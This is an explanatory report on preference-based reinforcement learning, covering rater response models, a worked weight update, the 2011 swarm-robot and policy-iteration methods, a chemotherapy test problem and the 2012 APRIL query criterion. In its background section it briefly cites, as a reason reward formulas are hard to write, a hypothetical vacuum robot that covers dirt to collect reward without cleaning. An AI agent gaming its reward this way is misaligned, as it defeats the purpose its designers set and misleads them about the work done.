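# Preference-based reinforcement learning from whole trajectories and simulated raters, and the move to short clips and non-expert raters

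## Learning a reward from comparisons: the background

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from judgments that one piece of behaviour is better than another. These judgments replace the formula that a designer writes in ordinary reinforcement learning to score everything the agent does. Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduced the approach in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF), now familiar from chatbot training, came later and at first meant the same thing. Many researchers now treat RLHF as a wider term that also covers corrections, ratings and comments in plain language.

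### States, actions, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, using a score as feedback. At each step the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation. For a robot vacuum cleaner, this might be its position, its battery charge and where the dirt lies. The agent picks an *action*, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number for that step. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability.

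A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $H$ the number of steps, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return, so a step that loses reward now can still be right if it earns more later. Preference-based methods that learn a reward for each step usually set $\gamma=1$. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the person judging a trajectory should not have to think about discounting, and that the sum stays finite without it because trajectories are finite.

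### Why a comparison is easier than a formula or a demonstration

All of this assumes that somebody can write down $r$. Wirth and colleagues give four reasons why this is hard. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, a reward usually has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and these two purposes conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a model of cancer treatment, deserve an infinitely negative reward, which the standard algorithms can't handle, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer may not know how much of one to trade for another.

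An alternative to writing the formula is to show the agent what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, as described by Ng and Russell in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the learner observes optimal behaviour and infers a reward function that explains it. This requires someone who can produce the behaviour. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for preference learning on robots, note that demonstrations are hard to collect when a robot has many degrees of freedom (joints that move independently). Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations generally do not determine a single reward, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act.

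They also say that a learner struggles to do better than its demonstrator. Wirth and colleagues go further and say that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the demonstrations without feedback on new trajectories. That claim is too strong, because Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, obtained policies that beat the demonstrator's own, judged by the demonstrator's preferences. They assumed that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally on hidden preferences, and inferred those preferences by Bayesian methods. Their title also suggests how close the two fields are. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a hidden utility from how a person acts, and preference elicitation infers it from how a person chooses between things the agent did.

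Another way is to have a person give rewards as numbers. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a trainer watch an agent and give scalar reward signals for its actions. The agent learned to predict these signals and chose the action with the highest predicted signal. On Tetris, it cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, which Knox and Stone reported was an order of magnitude faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. Their fuller 2009 account, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argues that anyone who knows the task should be able to teach an agent this way, whatever their programming skill. Preference-based learning has the same aim, but it typically infers step-by-step rewards that add up to a return and leaves the reinforcement learning algorithm to account for later consequences, whereas TAMER treats the trainer's signal as a judgment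 of the action that already takes those consequences into account.

Numerical scores are also harder for people to give. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found relative judgments easier than absolute ones and varied less in making them, partly because they didn't have to remember a scale that can drift. People can also compare attempts at a task they can't do themselves. For example, someone who can't steer a robot arm by hand can see which of two attempts spilled less water.

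How easy a comparison is depends on what the person is comparing. Wirth and colleagues note that choosing between two single actions is hard because the judge has to foresee where each one leads, while two complete trajectories show their outcomes. But even an easy comparison provides little information. Bıyık and colleagues observe that a choice between two options provides at most one bit. Much of the field's effort has gone into learning as much as possible from each answer.

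### The loop

Nearly every method in this literature runs some version of the same cycle:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records what it did.
2. The program picks two pieces of behaviour and asks which is better. This request is a *query*, and whoever or whatever answers it is the *rater*.
3. The program adds the answer to those it already has and fits a *reward model* to all of them, a function that gives higher scores to the behaviour that raters preferred.
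4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model in the place of a hand-written reward.
5. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

Some methods leave out step 3 and adjust the policy directly from the answers, and others learn only to predict which of two actions a rater would prefer. Kaufmann and colleagues report that methods with a reward model have become dominant. A reward model is convenient because it can score any number of new trajectories without another query, so the agent can train for a long time on few answers. Wirth and colleagues call the learned function a "utility" to signal that it need not match what the rater has in mind, as long as it makes the same policy come out best.

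The arrangement has two weaknesses. The reward changes while the agent is still learning. The program also fits the reward model to predict comparisons but then uses it to train a policy, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies.

### Two models of how a rater answers

Raters make mistakes and contradict themselves, so step 3 needs a response model: a formula for the probability of each answer, given the returns of the two options. By far the most common is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts it from the idea that each item has a hidden strength $p>0$ and wins a comparison in proportion to its share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{R}$, with $R$ the return, gives

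$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

where $A\succ B$ means that the rater prefers $A$ to $B$. This is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Put another way, the log-odds of preferring $A$ equal $R(A)-R(B)$.

Suppose two trajectories have returns of 3 and 2. The difference is 1, so the probability that the rater picks the better trajectory is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Returns of 103 and 102 give the same probability because only the difference matters, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the returns. The scale does matter, since doubling the returns to 6 and 4 raises the probability to 0.88. Bewley and colleagues divide the difference by a temperature $\beta$, and a high temperature represents a rater who answers more nearly at random. Nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a rater is careless with strong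 preferences or careful with weak ones.

The *probit* model reaches a similar curve by another route. It supposes that the rater perceives each return with a random error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and picks whichever looks larger. The difference of two such errors has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

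where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\sigma=1$ the returns of 3 and 2 give 0.76, and with $\sigma$ near 1.15 they give the logistic model's 0.73. The two then part company only for lopsided pairs. If the returns differ by 5, the Bradley–Terry model expects a wrong answer about once in 150 queries, and this probit about once in 950. A single absurd answer therefore pulls harder on a probit fit. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Bewley and colleagues replaced a normal-error model of this kind with Bradley–Terry in their own method and found hardly any change in the result.

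Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable, or equivalently minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over them. If the model gave an answer probability 0.73, that answer adds 0.31 to this loss, and the opposite answer would have added 1.31. Many studies also let the rater call a tie, which counts as half a vote for each side. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learned simulations of an environment, still describes the standard set-up as Bradley–Terry with a label of 0, 1 or 0.5. Some studies also offer "cannot compare" and discard those queries.

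### One update by hand

A small example shows how an answer turns into a reward. Let the reward be linear in two features, the metres that a robot advances and the number of collisions it has, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Because the reward is linear, the return of a trajectory is just the weights times the feature totals $\Phi(\tau)$ for the whole run, which is the form that Bıyık and colleagues use. (This $\Phi$ is a list of totals and has nothing to do with the normal curve above.)

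The learner starts with the weights $(1,0)$: distance is good and collisions do not matter. Trajectory $A$ covers 2 metres with no collision, and trajectory $B$ covers 3 metres with two. The returns are 2 and 3, and the model gives $B$ a 0.73 chance of being the favourite. The rater picks $A$. Differentiating the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood gives the update

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\bigl(1-P(A\succ B)\bigr)\,\bigl(\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)\bigr)$$

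where $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket in the middle is the model's surprise, here 0.73, and the feature difference is $(-1,-2)$. With $\alpha=0.5$ the new weights are about $(0.63,-0.73)$. Under them $A$ has a return of 1.27 and $B$ one of 0.44, and the probability that the rater prefers $A$ has gone from 0.27 to 0.70.

The learner now correctly penalizes collisions, but it also penalizes distance, which the rater may not have minded. The preferred run happened to be shorter, so a single comparison cannot show whether distance affected the rater's choice. Asking the rater to compare two runs that differ only in distance could settle this.

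Several early methods, including that of Akrour and colleagues in 2011, used a margin instead of a probability. Their loss is $\max(0,\,1-d)$, where $d$ is the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the other, so the loss is zero once $d$ is at least 1. In the example, $d$ is $-1$, the loss is 2, and a step of the same size moves the weights by the full $0.5\times(-1,-2)$ to $(0.5,-1)$. The returns become 1 and $-0.5$. Because the gap is now 1.5, the comparison has no further effect, whereas the logistic update would keep changing the weights by smaller and smaller amounts. A neural network reward model is trained in the same way, with the gradient passed back through the network's layers.

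### What is compared, and who compares

The label in this example showed which total was larger, but not which of the robot's steps made it larger. Identifying those steps is the problem of *credit assignment*, which gets harder as the behavior shown to the rater gets longer. This is why the unit of comparison is one of the two choices that distinguish the methods from 2011 to the present.

A rater may compare whole trajectories or *clips* (many papers say "segments"), which are short pieces cut from them. A whole trajectory shows the outcome, but its one label covers every step. A clip narrows down which steps could have led to the judgment and takes the rater less time, but it leaves out what came before and after. The same formulas apply to clips if the *partial return*, the sum of rewards over the clip, replaces the return, although a person watching a clip may not be adding up rewards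 at all. Clips cut from the middle of different runs also seldom start in the same state. Wirth and colleagues warned in 2017 that when two trajectories start in different states, the preference may reflect the luckier start rather than the better policy, and they knew of no algorithm that could deal with this.

The other choice is who answers. Early papers refer to an "expert", often meaning only the person whose wishes define the task. Later studies hired people with no special knowledge of the task. Many studies evaluate new algorithms with simulated feedback instead of human answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may be because asking people requires an interface, and their answers arrive late and vary in quality.

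A *simulated rater* is any program that answers queries in place of a person. There are two kinds, and they support quite different conclusions. One kind, the *scripted teacher*, computes its answers from the *task reward*, the benchmark's reward function, which the experimenter hides from the learner. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, already derived their preferences this way, from utilities observed for trajectories. The simplest scripted teacher always picks the option with the higher return. Others sample their answers using the Bradley–Terry formula or make errors of a prescribed type.

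A *learned simulator* is a model trained on human judgments or prompted to imitate them. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), for instance, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task and produces the preference labels.

A scripted teacher can answer thousands of queries without human labor, and the experimenter can then score the agent exactly, using the same reward that produced the answers. But the teacher's answers come from a hidden reward summed over steps, which is what the learning algorithm assumes about its rater. These experiments can therefore show that an algorithm recovers a reward when the assumption holds, but not whether it holds for people. A learned simulator need not satisfy the assumption and may come closer to human judgment, but someone has to check its answers against those of real raters.

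## Ranking whole robot runs, 2011

The two papers that started preference-based reinforcement learning appeared at the same European machine learning conference in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot perform complete runs and learned from a ranking of them. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) ranked the actions open to an agent in a given state. Both papers describe a human expert as the natural source of such judgments, but a program supplied them in both sets of experiments.

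### Why a swarm needs a judge

Akrour and colleagues worked on swarm robotics, in which many small and possibly unreliable robots do a job together. Robot learning usually relied on a simulator, but they saw two obstacles to simulating a swarm. The computation required grows faster than the number of robots, and manufacturing tolerances make individual robots differ, so a simulator calibrated on one robot may be inaccurate for another.

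Demonstration is also difficult with a swarm, because a person can hardly play one robot among many, and the designer usually knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot must do to achieve it. Akrour and colleagues compare this to designing the behaviour of a single ant so that the colony completes a task. Someone watching can still tell which of two attempts came closer to the goal, and Akrour and colleagues wanted a method that would need between a few dozen and a couple of hundred such judgments.

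Their method is a version of the loop from the background section. The robot demonstrates one policy at a time, and the expert ranks each new run against all the earlier ones. Between demonstrations, the robot practises alone and scores its attempts with a utility function fitted to the ranking.

### Turning a run into a histogram

The utility function needs a description of each run as input. Without a simulator, the program has no access to facts such as the robot's distance from its target, so Akrour and colleagues used only the sensor readings and motor commands that the robot already records. In their experiments, each time step produced a list $x_h$ of ten numbers (eight infrared readings and two motor values).

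The program groups these lists as they arrive. It keeps a set of reference points $s_1, s_2, \dots$, which the paper calls sensori-motor states. If a new list differs from every stored point by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in at least one of the ten numbers, the program stores it as a new point. A run of $H$ steps then becomes a histogram:

$$\mu[i]=\frac{\bigl|\{h:\ \lVert x_h-s_i\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon\}\bigr|}{H}$$

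Each entry in a run's histogram is the fraction of the run that the robot spent close to one reference point. Suppose a robot drives through open space for 1,500 of its 2,000 steps and follows a wall for the other 500. If each situation has its own reference point, the histogram's entries are 0.75 and 0.25. When the robot reaches a new state in a later run, the histogram gains an entry, which is zero for all earlier runs.

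Nobody has to design these features, and the robot can compute them on board. However, the histogram does not record the order of events, and it merges any two places that give the same readings. With $\varepsilon=0.45$ the number of states stayed below 1,000, but it grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks, which Akrour and colleagues name as the main limitation of their approach.

### Fitting a utility to the ranking

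The utility of a run is a weighted sum of its histogram entries, $J(\mu)=\langle w,\mu\rangle$. To find the weights, Akrour and colleagues used a *ranking support vector machine* (ranking SVM), a standard tool for learning an order from examples. With the runs numbered from worst to best, it solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_{i>j}\xi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\mu_i\rangle-\langle w,\mu_j\rangle\ge 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

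Each constraint requires the better run of a pair to score at least 1 more than the worse one. The slack $\xi_{ij}$ is the amount by which a pair falls short of this, and at the solution it equals the margin loss $\max(0,1-d)$ from the background section. The term $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ penalizes large weights, which discourages fitting the ranking with a few very large ones. The constant $C$, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how heavily a shortfall is penalized.

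A ranking of $t$ runs provides $t(t-1)/2$ constraints, so 39 runs yield 741. A person could rank 39 runs with at most 171 pairwise comparisons by repeatedly comparing each new run with the middle of the remaining list. The paper counts each demonstration as a single call to the expert, although placing it in the ranking can take several comparisons. This is partly why its counts look smaller than those of later studies.

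The linear form also offers a simple answer to the credit assignment problem. Because the histogram counts time steps, $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ is the average over the run of a reward that depends only on the current sensori-motor state. A state gets a positive weight if the robot spends more time in it during preferred runs, so the weight reflects correlation. Akrour and colleagues interpret a high weight as marking a state that helped policies stand out among those seen so far. A state can therefore have a high weight early in training, when most policies do nothing useful, and lose it later.

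### Why not score the network directly

The robot's policy was a small neural network with 121 weights. As a control, Akrour and colleagues fitted the utility to those weights instead of the histogram. In the maze task described below, they switched off every other aid to exploration so that only the accuracy of the utility mattered, and the version that used weights learned very little. In the full comparison, that version was no faster than a search with no learned utility, while the version that used histograms was about three times faster.

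Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) explained the failure in *APRIL*, a sequel about choosing which run to show. The expert's preferences concern the robot's behaviour, which depends very irregularly on its network weights. A tiny change to one weight may make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes the rest of the run. Two networks with nearly identical weights can therefore be at opposite ends of the ranking, which no linear function of the weights can express. Two runs with similar histograms are more likely to deserve similar ranks. A utility defined on behaviour also remains usable if the designer replaces the network with another kind of controller.

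### Proposing the next run

Since the utility is not a function of the network weights, the program can't follow the utility's gradient to a better policy. Instead, it uses an *evolution strategy*, a form of guided trial and error. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights of the best current policy to produce seven variants, has the robot run each of them, computes their histograms, and keeps the best. The noise widens after an improvement and narrows after a failure. The program repeated these steps ten times between demonstrations in the maze task and five times in a task with two robots.

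The best variant is not simply the one with the highest utility. A state that no demonstrated run has visited has a weight of zero, so the utility gives no credit for discovering it. The selection score therefore adds a term for diversity:

$$F(\mu)=J(\mu)+\alpha\,\min_{u}\Delta(\mu,\mu_u),\qquad \Delta(\mu,\mu')=\frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The minimum is taken over all demonstrated policies $u$. Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of states that only one of the two runs visited, and $c$ is the number that both visited. Two runs through exactly the same states have a diversity of $-1$. If each run visits ten states, their diversity is 0.5 when they share five and 2 when they share none. The program raises $\alpha$ after a demonstration that the expert ranks as an improvement and lowers it by a smaller factor after each failure.

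Networks with random weights mostly produce dull behaviour that nobody could rank, so the program starts by searching for a run that spreads its time over as many states as possible. This is the first demonstration, and the second is the run most different from it. After the first few steps, however, a random start did as well in both robot tasks, and with two robots the selected start may even have made the final result worse.

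### A proof for a river

Akrour and colleagues proved that the method keeps improving for one artificial problem, their version of *RiverSwim*. The robot starts at the left end of a row of $N$ positions and should reach the right end. A policy assigns "left" or "right" to each position. The robot gets no further than the first position assigned "left", so the furthest position it reaches describes its behaviour completely. The expert always prefers the policy that gets further.

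Suppose the demonstrated policies reached positions 3 and 7. The ranking requires the weights of positions 4 to 7 to add up to 1, and the solution with the smallest weights gives each of them one quarter. Positions beyond 7 have zero weight, so utility alone does not distinguish a policy that reaches position 8 from one that reaches 7.

The diversity term breaks the tie, because any policy already demonstrated has the minimum diversity of $-1$ and the policy that goes one step further has more. A policy that stops at 5 is also new, but it loses some utility, and if $\alpha$ is small enough, this loss outweighs its novelty. The program therefore selects the policy that goes one step further as soon as the random search proposes it.

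The search proposes it often enough. It flips each of the $N$ entries with probability $1/N$, and progress requires one particular entry to flip while those before it stay as they are. The chance of this is at least

$$\frac1N\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)^{N-1}>\frac{1}{eN}$$

For ten positions, the chance that a proposal gains a step is better than 1 in 28. So on average the search needs at most $eN$ proposals per step gained, and fewer than $eN^2$ for the whole river, or about 270 here. The proof relies on an expert who is always right and on behaviour that reduces to a single number, and it does not carry over to a maze.

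### Three tasks and an expert made of rules

Akrour and colleagues ran three experiments, averaged each over 41 independent runs, and compared the method with two main alternatives. "Expert-Only" used the expert's preferences to guide the search directly, with no learned utility to filter out poor candidates. Novelty search ignored preferences and always picked the candidate that differed most from earlier ones.

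The smallest task was a 4 × 4 grid that the robot had to cross from one corner to the opposite one within 16 moves. The task has $4^{16}$ policies, more than four billion, but the histograms distinguish only 6,334 of them. Novelty search found an optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, against about the 30th for the preference-based method, because trying something different each time is enough in such a small space. Over the first 100 demonstrations, however, the preference-based method found about 25 optimal policies and novelty search found two, since novelty search does not favor policies close to a good solution.

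In the maze, the robot had 2,000 steps to reach a green zone at the far end, and a perfect robot needs about 1,000. Its infrared sensors reach only six centimetres, so it can't tell apart places away from the walls. The preference-based method first reached the zone after 39 demonstrations on average, and Expert-Only after 140. Novelty search did worse than both.

In the third task, two robots controlled by the same network started at random positions in an arena and had to explore it together. This behavior is hard to find by chance because most policies send the robots off separately. Learning with the learned utility was about ten times faster than Expert-Only, and novelty search again came last, this time by a small margin.

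These savings apply only to demonstrations. The robot in the maze tried seven variants in each of ten rounds, so it made 70 practice runs for every demonstration. By the 39th demonstration it had made about 2,600 practice runs, or about five million time steps. That is easy in software, but on a physical robot it would drain the battery and cause wear, and somebody would have to carry the robot back to the start.

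Robot runs were easy to produce here because all the robots were simulated. Akrour and colleagues used Roborobo, a public robot simulator, to make their experiments reproducible, although their method was meant to work without a simulator. The learner still used only the robot's own log, as the method required. But the experiments could not show how the learner copes with motors that differ from robot to robot, which was half of the argument against simulation.

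The expert was also a program. In the grid and the maze, a rule favored the run that came closer to the goal or reached it earlier, and in the maze, differences below 50 units of distance or 50 time steps counted as a tie. For the two robots, the rule counted the distinct tiles that either robot explored while the two were close together. These rules are scripted teachers in the terms of this report. Their judgments are consistent and unaffected by fatigue, and they use exact distances that a person would have to estimate by eye. Akrour and colleagues conclude that the method makes no assumption about the teacher's level of expertise, but experiments with a rule that has perfect access to the task's measure of success can't test that.

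In one respect, these teachers were harder to learn from than most later ones, because neither teacher's criterion is a sum of rewards over sensori-motor states. The maze rule depends on the closest approach to the goal, and the other rule counts each tile only once. The learned utility therefore could not reproduce either criterion exactly, but it still ranked candidates well enough to make most of the demonstrations unnecessary.

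Near the end of the paper, Akrour and colleagues write that what the expert likes or dislikes "might be a fragment of the policy trajectory, more than the entire trajectory." The histogram is badly suited to this, because a 50-step manoeuvre that impresses the expert makes up only 2.5% of a 2,000-step run, and the ranking SVM also credits everything else the robot did. They suggest using multiple-instance learning, which would treat the run as a bag of pieces, at least one of which deserves the verdict, but they leave this to future work.

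### Ranking actions by trying them out

Cheng and colleagues had a different reason for using preferences. They argued that numerical rewards often require more precision than anyone has. The journal version of their paper, by Fürnkranz et al., gives the example of annotated chess games. Commentators mark moves with symbols ranging from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and they mark positions with symbols that show which side stands better. These symbols rank moves and positions but are not numbers that a program could add up.

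They built on *approximate policy iteration*, in the form that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003. That method samples states and tries every action in each one. After each action, a simulator follows the current policy to the end of the run, producing a *rollout*. The program runs several rollouts for each action and averages the rewards. If one action is significantly better than all others, the state and that action become a training example for a classifier. The trained classifier is the next policy, and the cycle repeats.

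This method gets no example from a state with two equally good actions, even if both are far better than the rest. Cheng and colleagues instead kept every pair of actions with a significant difference and used these pairs to train a *label ranker*, which puts all the actions in a state in order. Their ranker has one small classifier for each pair of actions, so 17 actions require 136 classifiers. In a new state, every classifier casts a weighted vote, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

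They tested it on two standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The usual versions have three actions, and they added versions with 5, 9 and 17 by dividing the same range of forces more finely. Fürnkranz et al. report what share of the sampled states produced any training data at all:

| Task | Best action only | All significant pairs |
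|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 actions | 59% | 74% |
| Pole, 9 actions | 27% | 78% |
| Car, 3 actions | 32% | 45% |
| Car, 9 actions | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the original method's success rate fell, while that of the preference-based method stayed about the same. A control condition trained the label ranker only on pairs that included the best action. Its success rate fell in the same way as the original method's, so the gain came from the extra comparisons rather than from the ranker.

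The preferences in this experiment came from comparing average rewards, so the study is about making better use of numbers the agent already has. It also depends on a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, which Cheng and colleagues call a strong assumption and Akrour and colleagues wanted to avoid. But restarting makes credit assignment much easier. Two rollouts from the same state under the same policy differ only in the first action and in chance, so after enough repetitions a consistent preference must be due to that action. The histogram method, by contrast, must infer from whole runs which states mattered.

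### What a death is worth

For the case where no natural number exists, Cheng and colleagues took a simulation of chemotherapy from Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), who had designed it to show how reinforcement learning could find treatment rules in a clinical trial. It became a recurring test problem for preference-based methods, and *APRIL* used it a year later. Each virtual patient has a tumour of size $Y$ and a toxicity level $X$, which measures how much the treatment has harmed the patient's general health. Once a month for six months, the policy chooses a dose $D$ between 0 and 1:

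$$Y_{t+1}=Y_t+\bigl[0.15\max(X_t,X_0)-1.2\,(D_t-0.5)\bigr]\quad\text{while } Y_t>0$$

$$X_{t+1}=X_t+0.1\max(Y_t,Y_0)+1.2\,(D_t-0.5)$$

A high dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and tumour size and toxicity each make the other worse. A tumour that shrinks to zero never returns. The monthly risk of death grows with the sum of tumour size and toxicity, through a hazard rate of $e^{-4+X+Y}$. The model does not represent any particular cancer.

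Suppose a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the full dose, tumour size falls to about 0.98 and toxicity rises to 1.25. After a month on a dose of 0.1 instead, tumour size rises to about 2.06 and toxicity falls to 0.17. Tumour size and toxicity add up to the same total in both cases, because the dose's effects on them cancel out. The risk of dying that month is also about 16% in both cases, so even the death rate can't be used to tell which month went better.

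Zhao and colleagues needed a single number to optimize. They gave $-60$ for a death, $+15$ for a cure, and smaller amounts for changes in tumour size and wellness. They penalized death heavily because survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials. Considering only these two numbers, however, four cures offset one death, so a policy that cures five more patients for each additional death would score higher. Cheng and colleagues count four thresholds and eight scores in this reward function, and note that Zhao and colleagues found their results sensitive to these values.

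They replaced all of this with an ordering. A course of treatment that the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient dies in both, the two are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one is better only if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity during treatment and the final tumour size, and strictly better on at least one. Otherwise the two are incomparable, and the learner gets no preference from that pair.

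Without numerical rewards, policies can't be compared by their average reward, so Fürnkranz et al. compared the probabilities of their outcomes. One policy is better than another if, for every possible outcome, it has at least as high a probability of reaching that outcome or something preferable. Suppose policy A cures 50% of patients, leaves 40% alive with a tumour and loses 10%, while policy B has 40%, 40% and 20%. A is better, since it cures more patients and keeps more alive. A policy C that cures 60%, leaves 10% with a tumour and loses 30% is neither better nor worse than A, since it cures more patients but also loses more. The method doesn't set how many cures would justify a death, so there may be many best policies, and somebody still has to choose among them.

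The learner trained on 1,000 virtual patients with four possible doses, and Cheng and colleagues tested the learned policy on 200 new patients. They compared it with giving everyone the same dose throughout and with choosing doses at random. No constant dose beat the learned policy on both toxicity and tumour size, and neither did any random mixture of constant doses. Fürnkranz et al. added that the learned policy's death rate ranked significantly better than that of every alternative they tried. None of those alternatives was trained on Zhao and colleagues' reward, with its values of $-60$ and $+15$, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn a sensible treatment rule from ordinal outcomes, but not that this rule is better than one learned from that reward.

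It also leaves open whether a doctor could have supplied the judgments. To decide between two doses for a patient in a given state, the program simulated ten pairs of treatment courses and applied a statistical test to the judgments. Four doses make six pairs, so ranking them for a single state took sixty comparisons of simulated treatment courses.

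## Choosing which comparison to ask for, 2012

The 2011 swarm robotics method picked the next run partly by a novelty bonus, which did not measure how much the expert's answer would help. In 2012 two groups studied the choice of query as a separate problem. Akrour and colleagues kept whole trajectories in APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning). Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the rater compare two short clips, only ten steps long in most tasks. Both groups tested their methods only with simulated raters, but the two simulated raters differ in how closely they match the learner's assumptions, which affects how much we can conclude from the query counts.

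### What an answer is worth

APRIL keeps the histograms and linear utility from 2011 but simplifies the expert's task. The robot shows one new run, and the expert judges whether it is better than the best run so far. Each demonstration after the first therefore requires exactly one comparison, whereas in 2011 the expert had to place each new run in a full ranking.

The ranking SVM returns a single weight vector, but many others fit the same answers. Akrour and colleagues call the set of all of them the *version space*, $W$, and score a candidate run by averaging over it. If $u$ is the histogram of the candidate and $u^*$ that of the best run so far, the *expected utility of selection* is

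$$\mathrm{EUS}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{w\in W}\bigl[\max\bigl(\langle w,u\rangle,\ \langle w,u^*\rangle\bigr)\bigr]$$

The maximum accounts for the expert's choice between the old run and the candidate. If the candidate turns out worse, the robot keeps the old run and has wasted only one demonstration.

Suppose two equally probable weight vectors remain, and the best run so far has a utility of 5 under both. One candidate has a utility of 5.5 under both, so its EUS is 5.5. A second candidate has a utility of 9 under one and 1 under the other. Its average utility is only 5, but its EUS is $(9+5)/2=7$, so the program shows the second candidate. EUS also rewards exploration for the same reason. When a run reaches a new state, no past answer restricts that state's weight, which may be high or low, and taking the maximum removes most of the penalty for low values. APRIL therefore needs no separate novelty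 bonus.

The criterion comes from research on online recommendation, where a system shows a customer a few products and learns from the customer's choice. The system tries to show something the customer will like and also to ask something informative, and these aims seem to conflict. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) prove that if the customer never errs and the system looks only one step ahead, the best set to recommend is also the best query.

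When a system asks a customer to choose between any two options $A$ and $B$, it next recommends the best option given the answer, which is $A'$ if the customer picks $A$ and $B'$ if the customer picks $B$. If the system showed $A'$ and $B'$ straight away, a customer who would have picked $A$ could take $A'$, and one who would have picked $B$ could take $B'$, so nobody would do worse than by answering the original query first. The most informative query is therefore worth no more than the best recommendation set. It is also worth no less, because after asking a query the system can always recommend the option the customer picked.

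This saves a lot of computation. To calculate a query's value as information, the system has to work out what it would recommend after each possible answer. For 506 products, Viappiani and Boutilier needed two weeks to do this exactly, two days to optimize the EUS exactly, and under a second to optimize it greedily, adding one product at a time. The saving is larger for a robot, because working out what to recommend after each answer means finding a new policy.

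APRIL gives up part of the guarantee, because one of its two options is always the best run so far, and the ideal pair may not include that run. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag defend this choice in a sequel, *Interactive Robot Education*. The expert already knows the old run and has to watch only one new one, which halves the work, and the program searches for one policy instead of two. They also cite a result for greedy selection, in which the option with the highest expected utility is chosen first and then its best partner. If the rater makes no errors, this secures at least 75% of the value of the ideal pair. The best run so far only approximates that first option, because a policy the expert hasn't seen may have a higher expected utility.

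### Two approximations

The average over $W$ has no simple formula, since the histogram may have hundreds of entries and $W$ is an irregular region in a space of as many dimensions. Akrour and colleagues begin by splitting $W$ in two. In $W^+$ lie the weight vectors that rank the candidate above the best run so far, and in $W^-$ those that rank it below. Because the utility is linear in $w$, its average over a region equals its value at the region's centre of mass. If $\bar w^+$ and $\bar w^-$ are the two centres, and $p^+$ and $p^-$ the shares of $W$ that the two regions occupy,

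$$\mathrm{EUS}(u)=p^+\langle \bar w^+,u\rangle+p^-\langle \bar w^-,u^*\rangle$$

This leaves two centres and two shares to find, and APRIL approximates both with the ranking SVM.

The program uses the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region in place of the centre of mass. An SVM finds this centre when it maximizes the margin. The program adds the constraint "the candidate is better" to the answers it already has and solves the SVM problem to get $w^+$, then does the same with the opposite constraint to get $w^-$. The two centres are close together in a compact region, but the ball's centre may be far from the centre of mass in a long, thin one, and this problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

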